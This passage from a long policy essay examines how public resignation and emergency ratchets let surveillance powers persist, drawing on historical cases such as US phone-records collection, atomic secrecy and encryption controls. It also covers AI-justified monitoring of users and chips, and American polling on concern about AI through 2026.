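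The focus groups included students, retired people, and people on low and high incomes, as well as groups of Muslim, South Asian and African Caribbean participants. Many thought monitoring had gone too far, though they often felt that terrorism and crime justified some of it. One young man thought surveillance was just part of the age: "Get used to it, I guess." Hardly anyone used encryption to avoid monitoring. They found the tools inconvenient or too technical, and some associated them with people who were "up to something".

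The activists were critical of the surveillance, but few were surprised by it. They resisted less strongly than might have been expected, given that British police had a history of infiltrating groups like theirs. Several organisations thought they had nothing to hide because their work was legal and mostly public. They generally left the fight over surveillance to specialist digital-rights groups, which they supported but felt unable to help.

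Dencik and Cable make a good case that people can dislike monitoring without resisting it, but a weaker case that a failure of imagination is the reason. Most participants knew little about Snowden's documents, and some confused him with Chelsea Manning, an earlier leaker. People may fail to think of alternatives because surveillance has narrowed their thinking, or because they know too little about the current system to suggest changes. Better information could help with a lack of knowledge fairly quickly.

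### What silence can mean

Interviews suggest several reasons other than contentment why people might not complain about a monitoring programme, and each would show up differently in a survey. A government that hears no complaints may still conclude that the public is content.

| Why people are silent | What they would tell a survey | How they would probably react to a scandal |
|---|---|---|
| They approve | They know about the monitoring and want it to continue | Support falls if the scandal reveals abuse or failure |
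| They are resigned | They dislike it but think that objecting is useless | Little surprise or protest, unless someone offers a realistic way to change it |
| They are detached | They rarely think about it, and their answers shift as the interview goes on | They turn away from the news, at least at first |
| They don't know | They can't describe the monitoring, or form an opinion on the spot | Opinion changes most, because the facts are new to them |
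| They are afraid | They skip the question or give a safe answer | They stay quiet until speaking seems safe |

People are resigned to monitoring when they dislike it but put up with it because resistance seems futile. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. It considers this a rational response and argues that companies' routine practices encourage it. *Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) puts more weight on shared feeling and describes how institutions lead people to accept that data will inevitably pile up. On either account, the monitoring itself helps produce people's silence, so those who run the system can't fairly cite that silence as consent.

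Detachment is harder to recognise. Ellis adapts the Stoic idea of *apatheia*, which meant training oneself not to be disturbed by things outside one's control. Some of the Londoners had apparently taught themselves to treat surveillance this way. One tried not to think about what happened to her shopping data, and another said that "you learn to block it". Ellis sees this detachment as a reasonable way to manage anxiety.

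A person who suppresses a worry can behave exactly like a person who has none. Someone who says "I try not to think about it" might instead be politely changing a boring subject. Researchers could test Ellis's interpretation by offering people an easy way to opt out. Those who were suppressing a worry should be more likely to take it than those who didn't care.

Some evidence suggests that people who stayed silent after Snowden's disclosures were often concerned about surveillance. Dencik and Cable cite studies that found a drop in visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism and in Google searches for sensitive terms. In one of their own focus groups, a young Muslim woman said she was scared to search for news about the Islamic State group in case someone took her for a recruit. People indifferent to surveillance would have no reason to change what they read.

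People who approve of monitoring may not ask for an inspector, though they might not mind having one. People who are resigned to it may not ask either, because they expect nothing to come of it, but they could become keen supporters once they see an inspector with real power. A survey that asks only whether people support a programme will miss this difference. It should also ask whether they know what the programme does and whether they think a complaint could change anything.

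### Measuring what people get used to

Hartzog and colleagues accept that testing for normalisation requires studies that follow people over years, but argue that lawmakers shouldn't wait for them. They favour limits on design, outright bans on some tools and rules that protect groups as well as individuals. If they are right about normalisation, people might no longer want the protection by the time the results came in, but if they are wrong, a ban could deprive people of something useful that they had freely chosen. A few studies give partial answers.

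In Finland, Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in 10 volunteers' homes and recorded the residents' use of computers, phones and other devices. *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012) reports on the first six months. The researchers tracked stress, anxiety, worries and attempts to find privacy, and concluded that people can gradually get used to surveillance even if they oppose it. The residents learned to live with the equipment, but they didn't necessarily come to approve of it.

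Ten households is a very small sample, and these had volunteered. They knew who was watching and why, and they could leave the study. Governments and companies rarely give the people they monitor that much information or choice, so the study may underestimate how much others would mind. On the other hand, the participants found even cameras in their own homes easier to live with over time, and few people ever face surveillance that intense.

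In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether people's expectations of privacy change when the law does. In 2014 the US Supreme Court unexpectedly and unanimously ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans just before the ruling, just after it, and again one and two years later. Just after the ruling, expectations of phone privacy rose slightly, but only among the 40% or so of people who had heard of it. The increase had disappeared a year later and had not returned after two years.

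This is evidence against the loop that Hartzog and colleagues fear, at least in its simplest form, because people's baseline expectations hardly moved even after a clear and widely reported change. But the ruling increased protection, and it was a single event that most people never experienced themselves. A doorbell camera on every street could still change expectations in a way that a news story does not, though that change might take longer than two years.

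In *The Surveillance Survival Paradox*, Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin (2025) compared people with very different histories of surveillance. In autumn 2020 they surveyed 3,221 internet users in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden, born in either 1946–1953 or 1988–1995. They also interviewed 71 people from the same generations. The older Estonians had grown up under Soviet rule and the older Portuguese under a right-wing dictatorship, while Sweden had long been a democracy.

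About 56% of the older Estonians and 51% of the older Portuguese knew or had heard of someone who hid political or religious activities to avoid trouble, compared with 21% of the older Swedes. But in all three countries, neither people's experience of state surveillance nor what they had learned of it from books and films predicted how much of it they would tolerate now. The survey therefore did not support the idea that years of being watched make people accept surveillance, or the idea that a harsh regime leaves them wary of it.

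In all three countries, older people were more willing to let the state monitor online communication for purposes such as preventing terrorism, while younger people were more willing to let companies collect their data. People who trusted institutions also tolerated more state surveillance. Older Swedes showed the same pattern even though they hadn't lived under a dictatorship, so that experience can't be the general explanation for the older generation's tolerance.

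Kalmus and colleagues nevertheless propose a "surveillance survival paradox", in which people who lived through a dangerous regime fear the present one less. They base this mainly on the interviews. Older Estonians joked about Soviet informers, and most saw modern monitoring as more thorough but much less dangerous. One found it funny that people now worried about being watched. The paradox could explain how some survivors think, but the survey doesn't show that survivors in general are more tolerant of monitoring.

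The younger generation's tolerance of data collection by companies is closer to what normalisation would predict. It was strongest among those who used the internet in the most varied ways, trusted the media and felt confident in their digital skills. Heavy use may have made data collection seem normal to them, but people who minded it less may also have chosen to use more services. One young Swede sounded resigned rather than approving, and saw no choice because her work required a phone. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether anyone's attitude changed.

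Many older women interviewed in Portugal didn't want to discuss the dictatorship at all, even though it had ended 47 years earlier. Their silence had little to do with getting used to surveillance. One remembered that her father listened to Radio Moscow and that the family couldn't tell anyone, which had made her "afraid of everything".

National history has shaped responses to surveillance in different ways. Murakami Wood and Webster report that Greeks generally resisted modern surveillance after their dictatorship, whereas Poles and Russians drew different lessons from theirs. In Germany, a 1983 constitutional ruling on privacy slowed the spread of street cameras and gave opponents time to organise.

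Estonia also shows that monitoring can become ordinary without losing its checks. The state keeps extensive data about its citizens, but they can use an online tracker to see which organisations have looked at it and ask for an explanation. People who use the tracker may consider the databases normal and still want to know who has looked at their records.

### Monitoring justified by the danger of AI

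Companies and governments have started or proposed monitoring people because of what someone might do with AI. The practices below were at different stages in 2025 and early 2026 and affect very different numbers of people.

| Practice | People monitored | Status | Who checks the monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chatbot conversations and referring some to police | Potentially every user | In force at OpenAI | Mainly the company |
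| Identity checks for powerful models | Software developers and security specialists | In force at OpenAI | Mainly the company, along with privacy regulators where they have jurisdiction |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Proposed by the US government in 2024; not final two years later | The Commerce Department would check the companies; Congress and the courts would check the department |
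| Tracking the location of advanced chips | Buyers of exported chips | Before Congress from 2025; Nvidia has developed optional software | The same bodies |

The first practice comes closest to mass surveillance. In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI explained that its systems send conversations to human reviewers when a user seems to be planning to harm others. The reviewers can ban the account, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may contact the police. OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Anthropic had announced a related measure that May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

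Inspecting conversations has features of both a nick and a chop, in the terms of *Privacy Nicks*. As with a nick, most users never notice it, and it probably does most of them no harm. But software can check every conversation far more cheaply than human readers could, and it reaches hundreds of millions of people, so in cost and scale it is much closer to a chop. People may accept it as a minor detail of the service because they see only the part that affects them.

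Monitoring built for one purpose can also easily be extended to others, a process known as function creep. A classifier trained to detect instructions for growing a virus needs only new examples to detect tax fraud or plans for a strike. Stored conversations can be put to new uses too. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The company opposed the order, which had nothing to do with violence or weapons.

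Not all public pressure so far has been for less monitoring. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and the company promised to change how it decides which cases to refer to the police. People who learn about conversation scanning from such a case will probably ask why the company didn't do more with what it saw. They are less likely to ask how many harmless conversations its reviewers read, or who would find out if a reviewer misused them.

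Identity checks affect fewer people. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a process in which organisations that want to build products on some of its most advanced models must have someone show a government-issued identity document. In February 2026 it added Trusted Access for Cyber, which uses identity checks to decide who can get more help with computer security work, because the same skills can protect a network or break into it. Showing a passport to use software would have seemed odd a few years ago, but small steps like these could make identity checks the normal way to get access to any powerful model.

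In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud computing companies verify who their foreign customers are and report when one of them trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal resembles the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

Chip tracking began with concern about smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include location verification. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. In December, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

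No survey seems to have asked the same people about any of these practices over several years. A survey on conversation scanning would be worth starting soon, while many users still don't know about it and researchers can record what they think when they first find out. Researchers would learn much less from public opinion on cloud and chip rules, because few people have heard of them and hardly anyone would notice them in daily life. Objections to these rules have come from those directly affected. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them, and the company replied that they did not and should not.

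## Why exceptional powers outlast emergencies, and what ends them

Monitoring that has come to seem ordinary can still end, as it did for some British street cameras when councils ran short of money. The sixth step of the causal chain is that governments still tend to keep powers gained in an emergency after the danger has passed. If so, people who stop paying attention when the danger recedes stop too early.

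The argument is named after the ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but not back. The economic historian Robert Higgs made it famous in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. As the Hoover Institution summarises the book, the American federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. It gave up much of the added power after each crisis, but never all of it.

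### How a temporary power becomes permanent

*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) attributes the ratchet to opportunists inside and outside government who use a crisis to get what they want. Some of the agencies, laws and court rulings they obtain outlast the crisis. A new agency's staff depend on it for their jobs, and they can usually find more work for it to do. Higgs thinks the most important lasting change is in what the public expects of government. An earlier article by Higgs and Twight, *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights*, described people adjusting first their actions and then their thinking to emergency controls.

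In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross focuses more on how emergency powers enter ordinary law. One of his examples is the right to silence, which stops a court from treating a suspect's refusal to answer questions as a sign of guilt. In 1988 the British government restricted this right in Northern Ireland, explaining that terrorists were trained to say nothing, but the order applied to every criminal suspect there. Six years later, Parliament passed almost the same wording for England and Wales.

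Gross thinks that years of debate had persuaded the British public that the right could be limited without serious harm. But he also reports that objections were much more intense in 1994 than in 1988. People objected more once the change affected them, and by then the government could point to Northern Ireland as a precedent. The public seems to have objected too late rather than stopped caring.

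People can also change their minds when they gain power. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that Jewish lawyers condemned as a grave danger to freedom. Israel kept the regulations after independence. Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical in 1951. His government later reformed the rules on detention but argued that a state under siege could not give up special measures. Almost all the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote.

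Officials also get used to the convenience of emergency powers, and their habit can keep a power in use even if the public never gets used to it. Israeli governments used another emergency power sparingly, and mostly for security, until the Yom Kippur War of 1973. From 1974 they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. Gross cites a scholar who saw a "narcotic effect" on officials, who could order strikers back to work instead of negotiating.

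Past spending and fear of blame both help keep exceptional powers in place. Once a government has paid for computers and trained people to use them, closing the programme looks like admitting waste, even though the money can't be recovered. A legislator who repeals a surveillance power gets little credit if nothing happens, but if an attack follows, opponents will blame the repeal, whether or not the power could have prevented the attack. Keeping a useless power is much less risky politically, because the harm it does rarely happens on a particular day.

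The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben makes the strongest claim, arguing in *State of Exception* that a measure meant to be provisional became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century. In *The state of emergency*, an extract on Generation Online, he traces the idea to a Napoleonic decree of 1811, from which French lawyers developed a "fictitious or political" state of siege, distinct from a military one. This history shows how early on governments separated emergency powers from actual fighting. But if the exception is now normal everywhere, his theory can't explain why governments give up some exceptional powers and keep others.

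### The case against a ratchet

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets emergency powers rise but not fall. They also find it implausible that people would keep agreeing to such powers without considering what happens afterwards. In their view, long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. They add that individual rights have grown too, which is not what one would expect from a ratchet towards state power.

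Posner and Vermeule also don't accept that lasting change is necessarily bad. Their *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) argues that emergencies often change politics for the better. It credits the American Civil War with the emancipation of slaves, the Depression with social security, and the Second World War with bringing many women into paid work. If emergencies can break up an unjust status quo, counting the measures that survive a crisis doesn't show how much harm the crisis did.

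Another difficulty is deciding how much power is too much. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would have granted. Similarly, after an emergency, a power has outlasted its justification only if a well-informed legislature would have ended it. People disagree about whether it would have for the same reasons they disagree about the danger.

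In *Terror Conflated?*, a review of Posner and Vermeule's 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*, the legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin objects that their evidence is almost entirely American and that research across countries consistently finds emergency powers persisting. She cites Britain's Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, which the government later exported to its colonies and which had a lasting effect on the modern executive. She also argues that officials carry what they learn from exceptional systems into normal ones, so the effects of an emergency are hard to undo even after its laws have gone. She proposes that courts and legislatures examine executive action more closely the further it gets from the original crisis.

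Part of the dispute comes from confusing persistence with a ratchet. Suppose each emergency leaves behind 4 units of extra power and emergencies come every 15 years. If nothing wears the power away, a government has 40 extra units after ten emergencies and will keep adding more. But suppose that courts, legislatures and budget cuts remove 5% of the extra power each year. Slightly under half of it survives until the next emergency (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.463), and the total settles at about

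4 / (1 − 0.463) ≈ 7.5 units

just after each emergency. Some power outlasts every emergency in both versions, but only the first is a ratchet. Ní Aoláin's examples are good evidence of persistence, and they don't show which version is closer to the truth.

Posner and Vermeule are right that the proposed mechanisms are incomplete. Agencies protect their budgets and politicians avoid blame in quiet times too, which is partly why farm subsidies from the 1930s survive. But their argument is much weaker as the Washington Examiner's review *Executive Action* states it, that restrictions "have never outlasted emergencies". The review's example is the Supreme Court stopping President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Court ruled in 1952, during the Korean War, so it refused him a power during an emergency rather than taking one back afterwards. Several powers in the cases below did outlast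 their emergencies.

### Six cases

The table compares six exceptional measures. Three responded to terrorism or disease. In the other three, the danger came wholly or largely from a technology, as it does with AI.

| Case | What people feared | What was exceptional | End date | Who could challenge it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bulk collection of phone records | Another attack like that of September 2001 | Records of millions of people whom nobody suspected | In the law behind it from 2006 | Almost nobody until the 2013 leak; then courts and Congress | Congress banned bulk collection in 2015; a narrower power lapsed in 2020 |
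| France's state of emergency, 2015–2017 | More attacks like those in Paris | House arrest and searches without a judge's approval | Yes, and Parliament extended it six times | Administrative courts, the Constitutional Council and Parliament | It expired in 2017, but milder versions entered ordinary law |
| COVID-19 contact tracing | Infection | Phones that recorded people's contacts or movements | In some countries | Courts and privacy regulators; users could delete voluntary apps | Most governments closed their systems by 2023 |
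| US atomic secrecy and the Atomic Energy Commission | Rival states getting the bomb | A state monopoly, and secrecy even for privately produced ideas | No | At first, very few people without security clearance | Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 and abolished the Commission in 1974; the secrecy rules remain |
| Recombinant DNA rules after Asilomar | Dangerous new organisms escaping from laboratories | A voluntary halt to some experiments, then strict containment | For the halt, but not for the rules | Scientists, city councils and later public members of the federal committee | Officials relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s |
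| US encryption controls | Enemies and criminals hiding their messages | Treating software as a weapon for export purposes | No | Researchers and companies, in court and in Congress | The government lifted most controls between 1996 and 2000 |

These six cases are included to show different ways that powers end, so they cannot show how often that happens. Four of them are American, and the list cannot include powers that governments have kept secret.

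### Terrorism and disease

The phone-records programme began in 2001 on the president's authority. From 2006 it relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act and on orders from a secret court that heard only the government's side. People who suspected the government was monitoring them had trouble suing because they couldn't prove it, and in February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related programme for that reason. Snowden's documents appeared four months later and included an order to the phone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now show that the programme affected it.

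An independent federal board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section expired at the start of June, and a day later Congress passed a replacement that left the records with the phone companies and let the agency ask for specific ones. The agency stopped using that system in 2019, after technical errors had given it records it had no right to, but the government still asked Congress to renew the power permanently. The power lapsed in March 2020 because legislators couldn't agree on the terms of a renewal.

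The request to keep an unused power is good evidence for Higgs. The outcome supports Posner and Vermeule, although it came 14 years after the first court order and required an illegal leak and a political deadlock.

France's emergency had none of that secrecy. The government used a 1955 law from the Algerian War, which Parliament revised a week after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The revision made it easier to put people under house arrest but removed an old power to control the press. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches. Within weeks the government also put climate campaigners under house arrest before a summit in Paris, though this had little to do with the attacks.

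On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that the state of emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into crowds in Nice and killed 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency for six months. It ended on 1 November 2017, when a new law gave the authorities some similar powers permanently and others temporarily. Officials now needed a judge's approval to search a home. The temporary powers were due to expire in 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021. The emergency had formally ended, but some of its powers continued with more safeguards, as Gross would have predicted.

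Contact tracing mostly ended, and the design of the systems helped. Germany and Britain used a method from Apple and Google that compared contacts on people's own phones, so when they closed their apps in 2023, there was no national register of contacts for another department to seek. Australia collected data centrally when someone tested positive, but made it a crime to use the data for other purposes. It shut its app in 2022, after it had found very few contacts that human tracers had missed.

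Singapore had promised to use its COVID-19 contact-tracing system only for tracing. In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could use the data in criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, the government passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes, and it later deleted almost all the data. Israel did the reverse, using a secret counterterrorism system to track people with COVID-19. The Supreme Court required legislation for this use and later restricted it. The security service kept the system after health officials could no longer use it.

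### When the technology was the danger

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a monopoly on the material for bombs. It also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Many scientists had campaigned for the new Atomic Energy Commission because it put civilians in charge instead of the army, and in that sense it began as a form of oversight.

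But the Commission used secrecy to protect itself as well as the bomb. In 1947 an official told staff not to release documents about experiments on humans that might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public did not get a full account of the government's radiation experiments until a presidential committee reported in 1995. The people best placed to object, including some of the patients, could not do so because they did not know about the experiments.

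The Commission also had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics thought it usually put promotion first. In 1971 a federal court ruled that it had failed to properly consider the environmental effects of reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate body. By then private companies had been building reactors for years, so many more outsiders had expertise, money at stake or a reactor nearby. Fewer people had a similar stake in ending the secrecy, and the 1946 principle survives. In 1979 the government used it to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case only after others had published similar information.

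Biologists dealt with recombinant DNA differently. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could restart under safeguards. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the safeguards into rules for the research it funded. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them.

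Over the next few years researchers tested the fears directly. In one experiment they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. Officials relaxed the rules in stages, and more than a dozen bills in Congress to regulate the research failed. This is the clearest of the six cases of justified relaxation, because people had independent evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

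The process still had flaws. The scientists at Asilomar were deciding on rules for themselves, and they set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was unimpressed and in 1976 halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it. The panel allowed the research to continue with extra precautions. The rules also had a lasting benefit, because universities still have local committees that review this kind of research and include members from outside the institution. Alarm about a technology produced oversight that outlasted the alarm, which fits Posner and Vermeule's argument that not everything an emergency leaves behind is harmful.

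Encryption had been a military concern for decades before ordinary people needed it to shop online. The US government listed strong encryption software as a munition, and in the 1990s it generally let companies export only versions with short keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days using idle time on ordinary computers. The controls made legitimate products unsafe, while people abroad could get stronger software elsewhere.

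Software companies complained that they were losing sales. Daniel Bernstein, a student who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued in court that computer code was a form of speech, and won in 1996. Supporters of another program, PGP, exported its code legally by printing it in books and scanning the pages in Europe. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list that year and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. Some reporting duties remain. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weakened software.

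### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is supposed to overcome inertia by making supporters of a power win a vote to keep it, rather than making opponents win a vote to end it. But the clause doesn't remove the fear of blame, since voters can blame legislators for letting a power lapse just as they can for repealing it. In 2003 Gross already doubted that the sunset clauses in the Patriot Act would make much difference.

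He was mostly right at first. Sixteen sections of the Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and after two short extensions Congress made 14 of them permanent. It gave section 215 a new end date, then extended that date four times between December 2009 and May 2011. In Britain, Parliament passed the country's first modern terrorism law, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, in 1974, within days of bombings in Birmingham, and similarly kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2000.

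American states of emergency are meant to end after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year since. The law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades Congress mostly ignored this duty.

A government can sometimes keep its powers after a sunset clause ends the law behind them. The main American law on export controls expired in 1994. President Clinton declared its expiry a national emergency and continued the controls under emergency powers. Commercial encryption came under that arrangement from the end of 1996, so the emergency helped keep controls on software in force.

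Repeated renewal doesn't prove that legislators have stopped weighing the decision. If they had a 20% chance of refusing each time, a power would still survive six votes in about a quarter of cases (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). They may also renew a power because the danger has continued, as it had in France after the Nice attack. To show that renewal has become routine, researchers would need to examine whether debates before each vote get shorter, whether legislators make fewer changes to the power, and whether they stop seeing new evidence about how well it works.

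Sunset clauses have worked better when legislators had something new to consider. The 2015 deadline for section 215 mattered because Snowden's documents, the board's report and the court ruling had all come out since the previous vote. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended on schedule in March 2022, by which time vaccines had made the disease much less deadly. An end date can force legislators to respond to evidence they would otherwise leave for later, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The deadline would probably do more if the law also required an independent report before each vote and gave its writers access to secret material.

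Sunset clauses can remove checks as easily as powers. Both parties came to dislike the law that provided for independent counsels to investigate senior officials, so Congress let it expire in 1999. If the body that oversees monitoring has an end date, the monitoring could continue with nobody checking it.

Gross prefers that, in an extreme case, officials break the law openly and then ask the public to approve or punish what they did. Not knowing which the public will choose should make them hesitate, and the law would stay as it was. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on officials admitting what they did. The phone-records programme began outside the ordinary law on surveillance, but its managers kept quiet about it. In 2008 Congress gave its approval after the event by protecting phone companies from lawsuits over their help with the president's secret surveillance, when the public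 still had no official account of most of that surveillance.

### What recurs where powers ended

In most cases where a power ended or shrank greatly, outsiders could find out what it did. Biologists published their experiments, mathematicians abroad could test encryption themselves, and programmers could read the code of many tracing apps. Americans learned about the phone records only through a leak. Atomic secrecy, which has survived longest, also most directly prevents outsiders from judging whether it is still necessary.

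Exceptional powers were also easier to end when the people they affected were organised. Software companies had lawyers and lobbyists, and molecular biologists had the support of universities. In France, searches and house arrests affected mainly Muslims, a minority with much less political influence, and softened versions of those powers became permanent. This suggests that a power can last despite strong objections from the people it affects, if they are few or easy for others to ignore.

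Evidence about the danger mattered most for recombinant DNA and COVID-19, because scientists could show that the modified bacteria were weaker than feared, and anyone could follow the number of deaths from the virus. Terrorism has no similar measure to show when the danger has passed. A year without an attack may mean that the danger has gone or that the powers are working, so both supporters and opponents of the powers can cite it as evidence.

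Broad public demand mattered less than one might expect from the ratchet argument. It was important in Singapore, and American opinion turned against the phone-records programme before Congress changed the law. But most people took no part in the argument over encryption, which specialists won for them. A small group with access to information and the courts can sometimes keep watch in the public's place. If such groups also lose that access, it is much harder to see who would end an exceptional power.

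### Where nuclear comparisons mislead about AI

People who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, and many proposals for governing it borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use this analogy. The differences these works describe between AI and nuclear weapons also affect how exceptional powers over AI would begin and end.

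The American government built the bomb and then decided who could know about it, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and already keep many of the details secret. Making AI developers show their work to outsiders would therefore be the unusual step. A government that copied the rules of 1946 would add official secrecy to commercial secrecy, making both the companies and the officials harder to check. The reviewed works give other reasons to be wary of secrecy. Toby Ord, who studies risks to humanity, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can harm decision-making inside organisations and the trust that countries need to cooperate.

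Bombs also need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count. AI models are software, and someone who steals a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Encryption is a better comparison in this respect, since American controls couldn't stop people from sharing code. But strong encryption runs on an ordinary computer, while training the most powerful AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Several of the works Hatz reviewed therefore treat chips somewhat as nuclear inspectors treat uranium, though chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect. Unlike controls on uranium, controls on chips would lose much of their value once someone had released a trained model.

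Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, but governments still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. That makes sweeping powers over AI harder to introduce and possibly harder to end. If a government never states clearly what danger a power is meant to address, nobody can show later that the danger has passed.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because history can warn people what not to do. Although AI is not a bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission is a good example, because it both promoted reactors and inspected them. A government that wants its own companies to win an AI race with China and also wants to regulate them has the same conflict. Moving reactor safety to a separate body meant that inspectors no longer worked for the agency that promoted reactors, though it did not settle every argument about them.

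The recombinant DNA case is more encouraging, but it is easy to misapply to AI. The government paid for much of the early research, so it could attach conditions to grants, and the industry was just beginning. AI companies have far more money at stake and don't depend on public grants. Biologists could also test a weakened strain of bacteria once and rely on the result for years. Tests of one AI model may reveal little about a more capable model released a few months later, so people who relaxed after the first good results could be relying on outdated evidence.

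## Public concern about AI and demand for oversight, 2021 to 2026

In the last step of the causal chain, fewer people demand oversight. If this happened with AI, support for independent checks on developers, or on whoever monitors them, should have fallen as warnings accumulated after 2023. Testing this requires asking the same question repeatedly, because a small change in wording can shift answers more than a year of news does. Most of the repeated questions come from American surveys, and more of them are about concern than about oversight.

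### Repeated questions

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fox News polls registered voters through a Democratic and a Republican firm working together. Its *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports how worried voters were about AI in December 2025, and its *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports how much voters trusted the federal government to regulate AI a month later.

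Three other pollsters repeated questions during 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a question from March about whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on Reuters/Ipsos polling about AI's effect on society. Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive groups, measured support for regulation in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also measured salience by asking people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

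| Series | Answer counted | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025) |
| Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (two years earlier), 63% (December 2025) |
| Fox News | Little or no confidence in federal regulation of AI | About the same since 2023, 63% (January 2026) |
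| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| The Straits Times, on Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative effect on society | Under 39% (March 2026), 36% (August), 39% (September) |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025), 66% (October 2026) |
| Navigator Research | AI is among the top five priorities | 7% (December 2025), 11% (August 2026), 16% (September), 21% (October) |

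Public concern about AI rose 14 points in Pew's surveys between December 2022 and August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out during that period, but OpenAI had also released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and many people were trying a capable chatbot for the first time. The surveys don't show how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from ChatGPT.

Pew's figure hardly moved for the next two years. People may have grown used to the warnings, so that new ones no longer added to their concern. Amodei's account, in which talk of danger gave way to talk of opportunity after 2024, would also explain why concern stopped rising. But if the warnings alone sustained concern, it is harder to explain why concern did not fall again as talk of danger faded.

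Strong worry rose by 7 points in the Fox News series over roughly the same two years, which suggests that opinion was less settled than Pew's figures imply. The questions measure different things, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become much more worried by 2025 and still given Pew the same answer.

In 2026 the questions about harm moved very little. The Reuters/Ipsos rise from 36% to 39% could be chance. If the August poll was as large as September's, which had 1,277 respondents, the margin of error for the difference is

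1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

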